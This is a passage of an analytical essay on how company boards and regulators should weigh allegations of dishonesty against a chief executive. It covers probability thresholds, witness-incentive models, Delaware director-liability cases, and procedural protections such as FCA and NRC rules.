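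The 96% figure assumes that the two allegations are independent. If they are either both true or both false, perhaps because both depend on the same witness's honesty, the chance that at least one is true is only 80%. *On the Inadmissibility of the Aggregated Probabilities Principle* (2014), a reply to Harel and Porat, argues that a correct treatment of the links between offences would make their proposal impractical. A board can also count the same evidence twice without noticing. If the chairman gives the second allegation an 80% chance of being true partly because he believes the first, he can't treat the two as independent.

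The chairman also needs to know whether the chief executive deceives people habitually or about serious matters, and the chance that at least one allegation is true often doesn't settle that. If ten independent allegations are each 20% likely to be true, there is an 89% chance that at least one is true, but most people who have run a company for ten years have misled somebody at least once. An allegation of lying also depends on both what was said and what the speaker knew. If it is 60% likely that the chief executive told lenders the customer had signed, and independently 60% likely that the chief executive knew this was false, the chance of a lie is only 36%.

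### How offenders and witnesses respond

The economists Pei and Strulovici object that Harel and Porat treat the offences and the evidence as fixed. Potential offenders and witnesses will learn how the judge combines accusations and change what they do.

In their basic model, a person has two opportunities to offend, and a different witness would see each offence. Each witness then decides whether to accuse. Witnesses want offenders punished, but some also like the person or hold a grudge against them. An accuser risks retaliation or stigma, which is worse if the judge acquits. The judge convicts if the probability that the person committed at least one offence is high enough. The penalty is severe compared with what the offender gains.

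1. The judge cannot convict on one accusation. If one accusation sometimes led to conviction, two always would, because a second accusation makes it more probable that at least one offence took place. With a severe penalty, nobody would then risk offending. But a judge who knew that nobody offended would have no reason to convict anyone, which would make offending safe again. The only stable outcome is that the judge acquits after one accusation and sometimes convicts after two.
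2. An offender can therefore afford one accuser but not two, and so commits at most one offence.
3. Someone who witnesses an offence can work this out. She realises that the other witness probably saw nothing and is less likely to support her, so she risks facing retaliation alone. A witness with a grudge who saw nothing has more reason to expect support, because the other witness may have seen a real offence. This discourages true accusations and encourages false ones.
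4. Accusations therefore become less informative. As the penalty grows, the likelihood ratio of two accusations together falls towards 1.
5. When accusations carry so little information, offending is less risky, and more people do it.

If the standard of proof is 90% and accusations carry almost no information, the judge can reach 90% only if guilt was already nearly that probable before anyone made an accusation. In the basic model, where everyone stands to gain from offending, the rate of offending rises to nearly 90%. When Pei and Strulovici add people who would never offend, the result is less extreme, but true accusers still expect less support than false ones. With more witnesses, each becomes more likely to accuse, but their accusations taken together are less informative.

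These results assume very large penalties in a simplified world, so they are not forecasts. But losing the job and the reputation that goes with it is a severe penalty for a chief executive, and Pei and Strulovici say their argument applies to firms deciding whether to dismiss someone.

In the model, judging each allegation separately avoids the problem. An offender then gains nothing by stopping at one offence, so a witness who sees an offence has no reason to think that the other witness saw nothing. Accusations become highly informative, and severe penalties make offences rare. But some verdicts look absurd. Suppose one manager has almost certainly abused exactly one of two subordinates, with a 49.5% chance for each, and another has a 51% chance of having abused a single subordinate. Under a more-likely-than-not standard, the judge clears the first manager and convicts the second. Pei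 and Strulovici accept that a firm would find it hard to stick to such a rule.

For organisations that will combine reports anyway, they suggest a milder penalty. Within a certain range of penalties, the judge can sometimes convict on one accusation, and a person who offends does best to offend at both opportunities. A witness to an offence then has good reason to expect support from the other witness, so true accusations become more common relative to false ones, and fewer people offend. But those who do offend commit more offences each, and the right penalty is hard to set because nobody knows exactly how much an offender stands to gain.

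Pei and Strulovici's 2021 revision of *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* is more favourable to aggregation. It seeks the rule that minimises offences while keeping the share of wrongful convictions below a fixed limit. Considering allegations separately is best when few people would accuse falsely and the limit is loose. Otherwise aggregation does better because it stops people from offending twice. But an innocent person then becomes almost as likely to be convicted as a guilty one, so any board that cares about fairness should be reluctant to aggregate.

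### When true accusers speak first

Lee and Suen (2020), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, study allegations of sexual crimes that leave no physical evidence and reach a more hopeful conclusion about accusers. In each of their model's two periods, a guilty person may harm one victim, while an innocent person may make an enemy who is willing to lie. Liars lose as much as victims do by reporting and gain as much from an arrest, so their motives don't distinguish them from victims.

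Lee and Suen's crucial assumption is that a victim is more likely to have a fellow victim than a liar is to have a fellow liar. Lee justified this in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Breaking the silence* (2020) by saying that sexual crimes "tend to be repeated".

The authorities in the model make an arrest only after two reports. Anyone considering a report, true or false, can wait to see if someone else reports first, and so avoid making a report that leads nowhere. But reporting first encourages others to follow. A victim has more reason than a liar to think there is someone else to encourage, so victims are more likely to report at once.

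In one of Lee and Suen's numerical examples, a victim has a 60% chance of having a fellow victim, and a liar has a 20% chance of having a fellow liar. About 41% of victims then report immediately, compared with 17% of liars. The table shows the resulting likelihood ratios and how each would change a 5% base rate. A late report here means a report of an old episode made only after somebody else has spoken.

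| Reports | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt report | 1.88 | 9% |
| One prompt report, then a late one | 5.14 | 21% |
| Two prompt reports | 7.24 | 28% |
| Two reports, if everyone always reported at once | 3 | 14% |

A late follow-on report deserves less weight than a prompt one because liars are more likely to wait until someone else has reported. But the reduction in this example is modest, and the late report still more than doubles the likelihood ratio of the prompt report before it. A board would be wrong to dismiss a witness for staying silent at first, since 59% of the true victims in the example do so. With other figures, a late report can be worthless. Lee and Suen find that when both victims and liars are very likely to be joined by another accuser, a late second report can slightly lower the credibility of the first.

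### Which model fits an executive?

In both models, accusers are more willing to come forward if they expect others to do so, but the models differ on which accusers expect this. Lee and Suen assume that offenders repeat themselves, so someone who has seen an offence expects that others have too. In Pei and Strulovici's model with severe penalties, offenders limit themselves to avoid a second accuser, so someone who has seen an offence expects to be the only one. Neither the order of events nor how calculating the offender is fully explains the difference. Pei and Strulovici argue informally that their result also holds when witnesses report one after another. Lee and Suen's result holds when offenders choose whether to offend in each period, provided that someone who gains a lot from one offence would gain as much from the next.

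Lee and Suen's assumption better fits an executive who misleads colleagues from day to day. Such an executive tells small lies to get through meetings and is unlikely to count how many people have noticed. Few boards have a known rule that a second complaint ends a career, so the executive has little reason to stop at one. The research on financial advisers who reoffend also supports this assumption.

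Pei and Strulovici's assumption fits a large, deliberate deception better. An executive who is about to falsify the accounts knows the consequences of being caught and will let as few people as possible see it. A true report of that kind may be the only one because the executive was careful, so the chairman should check it against the documents without waiting for a second accuser. Their model would also be more relevant if a board announced that it would dismiss any leader after a fixed number of complaints.

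Both models assume that a witness knows at once whether there was an offence, but people often don't know when they have been deceived. An employee whom the chief executive has misled may find out only months later, when a colleague describes a different version of the same conversation. The employee's report will then be late and will follow someone else's, like the reports Lee and Suen discount, but the delay is innocent. Leaving the company can also explain a delay, because Lee and Suen note that accusers may have much less to lose by reporting after they have left. A chairman should therefore measure the delay from the day the witness could first have known of the deception and safely reported it. For the head of sales, that day can be no earlier than the meeting at which the chief executive denied receiving any warning, even though the email about the faulty batch is older.

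## How sure must a decision-maker be before acting?

How strong a suspicion must be to justify an action depends on how much the action would harm an honest leader, compared with the harm it would prevent if the leader were dishonest.

### Weighing the two errors

Let p be the probability that a leader is untrustworthy, R the cost of wrongful removal and K the cost of wrongful retention. Removing the leader is a mistake only if the leader is trustworthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × R. Keeping the leader is a mistake only if the leader is untrustworthy, so its expected cost is p × K. Removal is the better choice when

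p × K > (1 − p) × R

which rearranges to

p > R ÷ (R + K)

If wrongly removing a leader and wrongly keeping one are equally bad, the threshold for removal is 50%, which matches the civil courts' test of more likely than not. But the chemical company's board might fear a toxic release so much that it considers wrongly keeping a leader nine times as bad as wrongly removing one. Its threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%.

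The chairman's estimate reached 14% after one credible report. That is high enough to justify removal under the formula, although a civil court would reject the same allegation because it is much more likely to be false than true. If a board removed leaders at that level of suspicion, about six out of every seven would be honest.

### Weak allegations outside the criminal courts

A Vermont jury acquitted a police officer of sexually harassing a colleague. The jury heard from only one complainant because the court excluded similar testimony from four other witnesses. The police department immediately reinstated the officer. *On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 1996) uses the case to argue that employers wrongly copy the criminal courts. The department seems to have adopted the court's standard of proof and ignored the excluded testimony.

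Schauer and Zeckhauser put "beyond reasonable doubt" at about 95%, which is the right threshold if convicting an innocent person is 19 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. They argue that the consequences of a decision should set the standard, whatever the alleged act. Suppose there is a 6% chance that an applicant for a teaching job harasses students. The school has other good applicants and can reject this one privately, without giving reasons, so hiring a harasser would be much worse than rejecting an innocent applicant. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold for rejection is 5%, and a 6% chance is enough.

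Schauer and Zeckhauser also defend adding up weak allegations. In their example, 2% of teachers are harassers, and each accusation has a likelihood ratio of 10. One accusation raises the probability to 17%, and three independent ones raise it to 95%. If three supervisors each judge one accusation alone, each arrives at 17% and does nothing. But the 95% is the probability that the teacher is a harasser, and Schauer and Zeckhauser go on to treat it as the probability that the teacher has committed an act of harassment.

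One proposal is to appoint a recorder, an idea adapted from competitive bridge. This official, who would have no role in promotions or discipline, would investigate each complaint and seal any that might be true but were too weak to pursue. The official would release the record only when the complaints together made it more likely than not that at least one incident had happened.

The argument is weaker for a serving chief executive than for a job applicant. A chief executive's dismissal is usually public, and Schauer and Zeckhauser say the resulting stigma means an employer should be more certain before acting. They would also require more certainty to dismiss someone than to reject an applicant. People build their lives around a job they already have, and their time in it without complaints is some evidence in their favour. An employer that keeps someone can also still dismiss them later,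 while dismissal is usually final.

How sure a decision-maker must be also depends on what the innocent explanation would be. Schauer and Zeckhauser imagine an applicant called Ralph Bizzle, one of 17 teachers with that name. One of the 17 has a conviction for child molestation. The chance that the applicant is the offender is about 6%, but they would hesitate to reject him because, if he is not, he has done nothing wrong. They are more willing to act on a 6% suspicion about someone who certainly touched students unusually often. In the chemical company's case, even the innocent explanation for the faulty batch may be that the chief executive forgot a safety warning, whereas the story about the inspection could be a mishearing.

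### Rumours, inflated stakes and further evidence

With a 10% threshold and a 5% base rate, one report with a likelihood ratio just over 2 is enough to remove a leader. A rival who knew this could force a removal with one plausible lie. Most rumours should have a ratio near 1 once the board traces them to their source, but a frightened board may overestimate it. Schauer and Zeckhauser concede that public decisions may need a minimum probability, because other people will copy a low standard and apply it to worse evidence. A board should at least refuse to remove anyone because of a report that nobody has tried to check.

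A leader's opponents can also exaggerate the stakes. If they persuade the board that wrongful retention is 99 times as costly as wrongful removal, the threshold falls to 1%. That is below the base rate, so the board would have to dismiss every chief executive it appointed. The formula gives this absurd result because it assumes that the successor will be honest. If the successor has the usual 5% chance of being untrustworthy, removal is better only when

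p > (R + 0.05 × K) ÷ (R + K)

When K is nine times R, this raises the threshold from 10% to 14.5%, so a 14% suspicion no longer justifies removal. The threshold never falls below 5%, however large K becomes, so high stakes alone can't justify removing a leader when there is no evidence against them. Exaggerating K can still lower the threshold considerably, from 29% when K is three times R to 14.5% when it is nine times R. The board should therefore write down what harm it fears and how a dishonest leader would cause it, preferably before any reports arrive.

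The most serious defect of the formula is that it offers only two choices, when a board can usually find out more. Suppose R is 100 and K is 900, and the board can search the chief executive's emails. The search would turn up something damning about 60% of deceivers and 3% of honest executives. At 14% suspicion, the expected costs are:

- 126 if the board keeps the chief executive
- 131 if it removes the chief executive, including the risk of a bad successor
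- 58, plus the expense of the search, if it searches first and removes the chief executive only if it finds something.

Removal without a search would be best only above about 29%, or if serious harm might happen before the search was finished.

Skipping such a search was expensive for McDonald's. In October 2019 its board learned that the chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, was in a prohibited relationship with an employee. According to *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023), a Delaware judge's ruling on a shareholder lawsuit, outside lawyers questioned only Easterbrook and the employee, did not search his email or devices, accepted his denial of other relationships, and reported back in eight days. The board dismissed him "without cause", which let him leave with pay and shares that the company valued at about $47.5 million.

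In July 2020 another employee's report led to a fuller investigation. Investigators found that Easterbrook had sexual relationships with at least three more employees and sent dozens of explicit images and videos from his company email account. McDonald's sued him, and he returned or gave up cash and shares worth $105 million. The company could have searched its email system in 2019 for a tiny fraction of that amount.

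### The civil standard of proof

A regulator that accuses someone of a particular act usually has to prove it to the civil standard, as in the Staley case. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the US Supreme Court let the Securities and Exchange Commission use this standard to bar a man from the investment business for fraud. He had argued that such a severe penalty required "clear and convincing" evidence, which Schauer and Zeckhauser put at roughly 75%.

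The House of Lords held in *In re B*, a 2008 English child-protection case, that the civil standard of proof stays the same however serious the allegation. A serious allegation may still need stronger evidence if the conduct is rare. Lord Hoffmann had earlier given the example that it takes better evidence to show that an animal in Regent's Park was a lioness than to show that it was an Alsatian. If 5% of chief executives do something, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio above 19 to make it more likely than not that a particular one did it. If one in a thousand does it, the ratio must exceed 999.

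But serious misconduct is not always unlikely in the circumstances. Suppose an expert proves that someone backdated the memo at the chemical company, and only the chief executive and the assistant had access to the file. One of them must have done it, so the chief executive can no longer argue that he or she is probably innocent because few people backdate memos.

English family law also offers a strong argument against acting on suspicion. In *In re H* (1996), a girl accused her mother's partner of sexual abuse, and the local authority sought to protect her younger sisters by taking them into care. The trial judge thought there was a real possibility that she was telling the truth, but was not satisfied that it was more likely than not, which is the civil standard of proof. The House of Lords held, by three to two, that this was not enough. A court could act on a real possibility of future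 harm, but only if it based its prediction on past facts proved to the civil standard.

This rule protects parents from losing their children over accusations they can't disprove, but it can also require a court to disregard a 45% chance of abuse. A board has less reason to be so strict, because it is ending an employment contract and has milder options. But it should apply at least the civil standard before saying publicly that a leader deceived it, since that is a claim about a past act. A lower probability may justify deciding that it can no longer rely on the leader, as long as it doesn't present that decision as a finding of guilt.

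### Measures short of removal

The same arithmetic applies to milder measures. If a measure costs c when the leader is trustworthy, and prevents a share s of the harm when the leader isn't, it is better than doing nothing when

p > c ÷ (c + s × K)

The table uses invented harm scores, with wrongful removal set at 100. The last two rows also assume a 5% chance that the successor is untrustworthy.

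| Measure | Cost if the leader is trustworthy | Share of harm prevented | Suspicion needed if K is 900 | Suspicion needed if K is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written confirmation of important statements | 1 | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| Direct board access to staff and documents | 2 | 25% | 1% | 7% |
| Inquiry | 5 | 40% | 1% | 11% |
| Separation of roles | 15 | 35% | 5% | 30% |
| Temporary leave | 30 | 40% | 8% | 43% |
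| Non-renewed contract | 60 | 70% | 13% | 49% |
| Removal | 100 | 100% | 14.5% | 52.5% |

The exact percentages matter less than the order. When the stakes are high, the first three measures are worthwhile even below the 5% base rate. A company with dangerous plants should therefore check important claims, require written confirmation and give directors access to staff, whoever the chief executive is and before anyone has complained. Because these checks would apply to every chief executive, using them wouldn't imply that any particular one is suspected of wrongdoing. Written confirmation also produces better evidence, since a chief executive who has signed a statement that an inspection is complete can't later say that the plant manager misheard.

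Separating roles means taking some power from the leader, for example by having the head of safety report to the board. Temporary leave is most useful when a leader could pressure witnesses or delete files. Boards often describe it as neutral, but colleagues may treat it as a sign of guilt, so it should be short. Letting a contract expire causes less scandal than dismissal, but gives little protection if the contract has years to run.

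A final warning is another option, although Schauer and Zeckhauser point out that under a known system of warnings, people learn they can misbehave once. McDonald's gave one to David Fairhurst, its head of human resources, in 2018 after more than thirty employees saw him pull a colleague onto his lap. He lost half of his target bonus and signed a "Last Chance" letter. The board dismissed him for cause in November 2019, after more misconduct. The letter probably made the dismissal easier, but it also left him in charge of harassment complaints for almost another year. Pei and Strulovici found that milder measures can also make reports more reliable.

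### One case, step by step

Suppose the chemical company's board already uses written confirmations and lets directors speak to any employee. Before anyone complains, the board thinks there is a 5% chance that the chief executive is a habitual deceiver. It considers keeping a habitual deceiver nine times as bad as removing a chief executive who isn't one.

1. The finance director reports what the chief executive told the lenders. The probability rises to 14%, and the board arranges a private search of the chief executive's dealings with the lenders.
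2. The search finds nothing damning. If it would have caught 60% of deceivers, as in the earlier example, the probability falls to 6%. The chief executive stays, and the board has the head of safety report to it directly.
3. The head of sales produces the emailed warning about the faulty batch and the chief executive's reply. So far, only the head of sales says that the chief executive later denied receiving any warning. The chairman gives this report a ratio of 3, which raises the probability to 16%. That is slightly above the threshold for removal, but the board can check the story within a week. It puts the chief executive on leave for that week, because the chief executive could put pressure on the other people who were at the meeting.
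4. If the minutes and two other people confirm the denial, the chairman raises the ratio for this episode to 20, and the probability reaches 57%. The board should then remove the chief executive, unless the chief executive has a good answer to the evidence. If the minutes show that the chief executive said only that no customer had complained, the probability returns to 6% and the chief executive goes back to work.

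If instead the minutes didn't mention the matter and the witnesses disagreed, the probability would stay at about 16%. The chairman's figures are too rough to distinguish that from 14.5%. If the contract was about to end, the board could reasonably let it expire.

A shoe retailer that considered the two errors equally bad would have a harder decision at step 4, because 57% is barely above its threshold of 52.5%.

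### What Delaware law requires of directors

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors can be personally liable for ignoring warning signs. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the state's Supreme Court said that directors could trust employees until something gave them cause for suspicion, and did not have to run a "corporate system of espionage". But directors could be liable if they had "recklessly reposed confidence in an obviously untrustworthy employee".

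The *Caremark* decision of 1996 added a duty for directors to try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to the board. Under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, either by not trying to set up such a system or by consciously failing to monitor it. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, because the board seemed to have no system for monitoring food safety. That claim became the first under *Caremark* to reach trial, and the trial ended in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described the directors as very likely to win.

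The McDonald's case shows how little the law requires of directors once they respond to warnings. Shareholders accused the board of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. Laster agreed that the directors had received clear warnings by the end of 2018, including a strike in ten cities and Fairhurst's own conduct. But they had then brought in consultants, new training and a hotline, which was enough to rule out bad faith despite signs that the problem continued. Laster also refused to hold them liable for the hasty inquiry into Easterbrook. He thought they had decided poorly, but the business judgment rule protects decisions that directors make in good faith and without a personal interest.

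The rule also protects boards that remove a chief executive. Akin's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under The Business Judgment Rule* (2026) reports that the same judge upheld a dismissal in a dispute over a family business. Delaware law therefore requires directors to respond to a serious warning but rarely specifies how.

Courts differ on how clear the warning must be. In August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Boeing's directors had ignored safety problems. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) says that a warning must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company. But *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a case about illegal overdraft charges at Regions Bank in which a single complaint was enough for the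 claim to survive. The email about the faulty batch would be more likely to count as a warning than a complaint that the chief executive exaggerates. Directors who ignored all five reports might still escape liability, but that would not mean they had handled the reports well.

Executives below the board have duties too. In January 2023, in an earlier ruling in the McDonald's case, Laster held that officers must address warning signs in their own area or report them upward. An officer who receives credible information that the company is breaking the law can't dismiss it as someone else's concern. Liability again requires bad faith. The ruling let a claim against Fairhurst proceed, but the court dismissed the whole lawsuit that March, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit* (2023). Sidley (2026) describes a later case involving a bankrupt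 company, in which the court dismissed claims that the directors had ignored warnings but let some similar claims against two officers continue because of internal messages. A finance director who deliberately hides evidence that the chief executive misled lenders may therefore run a greater legal risk than directors who never hear about it.

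## What process is an accused leader owed?

An accused leader should be told the allegations, see enough of the evidence to answer it, and get a decision from someone who did not make the accusation. The law requires regulators to provide these protections. A private board can often dismiss a chief executive without them, but it is then more likely to get the facts wrong.

### How each protection improves the decision

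In 1980 the Cleveland school board discovered that one of its security guards, James Loudermill, had a conviction for grand larceny. He had written on his job application that he had no felony convictions, so the board dismissed him for dishonesty without asking him about it. Loudermill said he had thought the conviction was for a lesser offence. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that before dismissing a public employee who has a right to keep the job, the employer must explain the charge and the evidence and let the employee reply. The board could prove from a document that Loudermill's statement was false, but only he could explain what he had believed when he made it.

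A leader's answer to a charge is also evidence. Suppose one report has raised the chairman's estimate that the chemical company's chief executive is a deceiver from 5% to 14%. Suppose also that, if told the details, an honest chief executive could answer convincingly 60% of the time and a deceiver 10% of the time. A convincing answer then lowers the estimate to about 3%, while failure to give one raises it to about 27%. If the charge is too vague for anyone to answer, the estimate stays at 14%.

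To answer an allegation, an accused leader needs to know what it is and see the evidence behind it. The leader also needs time to check their files, because people who answer from memory make avoidable mistakes. An impartial decision-maker is less likely than the investigator to read every ambiguous email as confirmation of the allegation. Having to give written reasons makes the decision-maker address the leader's best points, and a review lets someone else check that they did.

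### Regulators and private boards

In America the constitutional right to due process binds public bodies, not private companies. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits, courts decide how much process someone is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce mistakes, and what it would cost the government.

A private board doesn't have to do this. Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any legal reason. Chief executives usually have contracts, but these typically let the board dismiss them without cause if it pays severance. Proving misconduct often affects only how much the company pays, as it did at McDonald's. In Britain, shareholders can remove a director by a simple majority vote, although the Companies Act 2006 entitles the director to speak at the meeting.

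This freedom is reasonable, because a company should not have to prove that a leader lied before removing one it can't rely on. But the *Mathews* questions are still useful to a board, because a chief executive has a great deal to lose and a meeting to hear their answer is easy to arrange.

### The FCA: from warning notice to tribunal

When the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wants to ban or fine a banker, it follows these steps:

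1. The investigators recommend action to the Regulatory Decisions Committee (RDC). According to the FCA's *The nature and procedure of the RDC*, nobody on this committee works for the FCA except its chairman, and it has its own lawyers. The law requires the decision-makers to include someone who was not directly involved in establishing the evidence, as the FCA's *Decision Procedure and Penalties Manual* (2026) explains.
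2. If the RDC agrees, it issues a warning notice, which sets out the proposed action and the right to respond. The accused can normally see the material the FCA relied on, and other material that might undermine its case. The FCA can withhold some of this, for example in the public interest, but should give reasons, according to Collyer Bristow's *Practical guidance for dealing with a Regulatory Decisions Committee action* (2020).
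3. The accused has at least 14 days to answer and can ask for more. They can also address the RDC in person, with a lawyer. The investigators may reply, but the accused can then respond to their points. From the warning notice onwards, the RDC may not discuss the case with the investigators unless the accused is present or has a chance to respond. If the accused doesn't answer at all, the FCA treats the allegations as undisputed.
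4. The RDC either drops the case or issues a decision notice, which summarises the accused's main arguments and how the RDC dealt with them.
5. The accused can refer the case to the Upper Tribunal, which is independent of the FCA and hears the case afresh. In one recent case, described in Financial Reporter's *FCA signals tougher approach to individual fines in enforcement shake-up*, it upheld bans on two men but cut one man's fine from £311,762 to £265,071.

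The RDC stage has a weakness when a case depends on disputed testimony, because the RDC can't compel witnesses to attend and may take into account the investigators' opinions about which witnesses are reliable. The accused may have to go to the tribunal to see an accuser cross-examined, which takes time and money. The FCA may also publish information about a warning notice before the accused has answered the main case, although it normally gives them 14 days to object to the announcement.

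FCA staff now make some decisions without the RDC, including decisions on many contested applications for approval. In these cases, they take written arguments and hear people in person only in exceptional circumstances. The same lawyers may advise both the staff who recommend action and the staff who decide, as the FCA acknowledged when it proposed the change. A newcomer whom the FCA turns down may therefore get a weaker hearing than a serving banker it wants to ban.

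### The NRC: losing access first

Under eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, the American rule as it stood in July 2026, if a plant's reviewing official has reason to doubt a worker's trustworthiness, the worker loses unescorted access while the official investigates. This restriction protects the plant before the worker is heard.

If the company then denies access permanently, it must tell the worker why, let them provide more information, and arrange an impartial review by managers who are independent of the decision. The worker stays out in the meantime. On written request, the company must promptly hand over all its information about the decision. It may black out the names of its sources, and the rule gives the worker no right to question those sources.

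Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules limit the damage a false alarm does to a worker. If a company temporarily withdraws a worker's access for a check that is outside the worker's control, it must not describe this to other employers as a denial. If the worker passes, the company must remove from the worker's records anything that could link them to the withdrawal. Boards could follow similar rules when they put a leader on leave, although they can't erase press reports.

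The NRC's own security clearances come with stronger protections. Its policy is to handle them according to ["traditional American concepts of justice"]. The commissioners must review a case themselves if officials recommend against someone who has had no chance to cross-examine hostile witnesses, according to CustomsMobile's *Action by the Commission*. Someone seeking access to secrets could therefore have more chance to challenge an accuser than someone seeking access to a reactor.

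### What courts expect of employers

*British Home Stores v Burchell*, a 1978 case about a shop worker suspected of dishonest staff purchases, set the main British test for whether it is fair to dismiss someone over suspected misconduct. An employment tribunal asks whether the employer genuinely believed the employee was guilty, had reasonable grounds for that belief, and had investigated as much as was reasonable. The tribunal does not decide whether the employee was actually guilty. A dismissal can therefore be fair even if the employee was innocent, and an employer that didn't investigate properly can lose a claim brought by an employee who was guilty.

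*Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall International* (1998) is closer to the problem of judging a leader. Two employees accused Ralph Cotran, a senior vice-president at an insurance broker, of sexual harassment. He denied it. The company interviewed 21 people who had worked with him, believed the accusers and dismissed him. He sued, claiming an implied contract that allowed dismissal only for good cause. The jury decided he had not done what the company accused him of, and awarded him $1.78 million.

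The California Supreme Court held that the jury should have decided whether the company had reached its conclusion honestly, on substantial evidence, after an appropriate investigation in which the employee had notice and a chance to respond. The court thought employers could not run their businesses if juries retried every dismissal. But it noted that a different standard might apply if a written contract expressly promised dismissal only for good cause, as many chief executives' contracts do when severance is at stake.

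Both tests protect an employer that makes an honest mistake after a careful investigation. They are sensible rules for deciding whether to award damages, but passing them doesn't make the employer's conclusion true. A board that wins under *Cotran* has shown only that it behaved reasonably, so it should not announce that the court found its former chief executive guilty.

None of the four procedures bans hearsay or requires the accuser to face the accused before the first decision.

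| Procedure | Hearsay | Anonymous evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FCA | The RDC can consider any relevant information. The tribunal can admit hearsay but may give it little weight. | Possible, but the accused can normally see the material used, and the tribunal can exclude unfair evidence. |
| NRC plant access | Allowed, including a person's reputation. | The company knows the source but can hide the name from the worker. |
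| *Burchell* | Allowed if it gives reasonable grounds after a reasonable investigation. | Allowed with precautions. |
| *Cotran* | Allowed if the investigation was appropriate and the evidence substantial. | No fixed rule, but the employee must know enough to respond. |

### When the details would identify the reporter

Suppose only the chief executive and the former assistant ever had access to the backdated memo. If the chairman names the memo, the chief executive will know who complained, but if the chairman doesn't name it, an honest chief executive can't produce the draft that explains it. Early notice also gives a dishonest chief executive time to delete files, threaten the assistant or agree on a story with friends.

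The House of Lords faced a more extreme version of this in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), which concerned terrorism suspects whose movements the government had restricted. The Lords ruled that the government could keep its sources secret but had to tell each suspect enough about the allegations to let him answer them. Its case could not rest decisively on material he had no chance to challenge. A board can likewise disclose the allegation and keep the source secret where possible.

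British employment law includes practical advice on using evidence from anonymous informants. In *Linfood Cash & Carry v Thomson* (1989), an appeal tribunal advised employers to write down the informant's full account, including when, where and how clearly they saw the events. The employer should then look for corroboration and for any reason the informant might have to lie. The manager deciding the case should meet the informant, give the accused a version of the statement without identifying details, and put the accused's questions to the informant. But the courts allow exceptions. In *Ramsey v Walkers Snack Foods* (2004), the appeal tribunal upheld dismissals for theft even though the informants' statements were heavily edited and the deciding managers had not met them. The informants had refused to help on any other terms.

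An edited summary works well when many people could have been the source. Several people may know what the chief executive told the lenders, so the chairman can describe that allegation in full. To make the source of the memo allegation less obvious, he could have an investigator ask about a dozen documents from the same period, including the memo. A chief executive who had backdated only that memo might still guess who the source was.

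An independent investigator can also carry questions between the two sides without revealing who is answering. The accused then has to trust the investigator to ask the questions properly. This is a poor substitute for cross-examination if the whole case depends on whether one witness is honest, but it is often good enough if the witness only points to a document.

Preserving evidence before giving notice of the allegation does the least harm to an honest leader. The board should have someone outside the chief executive's control copy the relevant emails, files and phone records, and take each witness's account separately. Neither side can then easily change its story to fit what it learns later. The board can give notice soon afterwards, since it no longer has much reason to keep the allegation secret.

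Copying files doesn't protect the assistant from a threatening phone call, so the board should also order the chief executive not to retaliate or contact witnesses about the case. If there is a real risk that the chief executive will do so anyway, the board should put him or her on temporary leave, with pay, access to the documents needed for a defence, and a date for reviewing the leave.

If the reporter will not allow any useful disclosure, the board should treat the report as a lead, as Japan's nuclear regulator did with the tip-off about earthquake data, and look for evidence it can show the accused. If it finds none, it can keep the tighter checks that would apply to any chief executive, but it should not remove someone over an allegation they have never had a chance to answer.

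### Commissioning an outside investigation

An accused chief executive should not choose the investigators, and neither should the company's general counsel, who usually reports to the chief executive. A small group of independent directors should hire the investigators, set their fee and receive their findings. The directors should avoid a law firm that has worked closely with the accused or hopes for more business from the company's management.

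The inquiry should cover the specific allegations and any related conduct that the investigators come across. An inquiry as narrow as the first one at McDonald's can miss most of the misconduct. But an unlimited search is unfair, since it will find something embarrassing about almost anyone. The investigators should record how many people they approached, speak to people the accused suggests, and look as hard for times the leader was candid as for lies.

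Investigators should promise witnesses only as much confidentiality as they can deliver. A court may later order the company to hand over interview notes, and the company's lawyers represent the company, not the witness. The board should release former staff from any agreement that would stop them talking to the investigators. It should not pay witnesses for their accounts, because payment gives the accused a good reason to doubt those accounts.

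The investigators should write a report that gives the evidence, the accused's answer, the standard of proof and a conclusion for each allegation. They should not treat "not substantiated" as meaning "false". The accused should have a chance to correct factual errors before the report is final. Lawyers sometimes prefer to report orally, because opponents in a lawsuit could demand a written report. But when the next complaint arrives, later directors may need to know exactly what the earlier inquiry examined, and an oral report would leave them relying on their colleagues' memories. A board can protect witnesses by publishing only a summary, as OpenAI did after the review of Altman's dismissal, but then outsiders can't check the reasoning.

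### The Nonlinear dispute

In September 2023, Ben Pace published a long post about Nonlinear, a small charity in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Pace had managed a shared office that Nonlinear's founders asked to visit. After hearing complaints about the founders, he spent months interviewing people who knew them. He had no power over the charity, but his post could badly damage its reputation.

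Pace reported that two former employees, whom he called Alice and Chloe, had lived and travelled with the founders and become financially and socially dependent on them. He wrote that Chloe received only $1,000 a month plus living expenses and drove without a licence for a month or two for her job, and that the founders asked Alice to bring illegal drugs across a border. He was 85% confident that both had credible reason to fear retaliation, to a degree unknown at comparable organisations. He warned readers that he had mainly searched for negative information, and said he would pay Alice and Chloe $5,000 each of his own money after publication.

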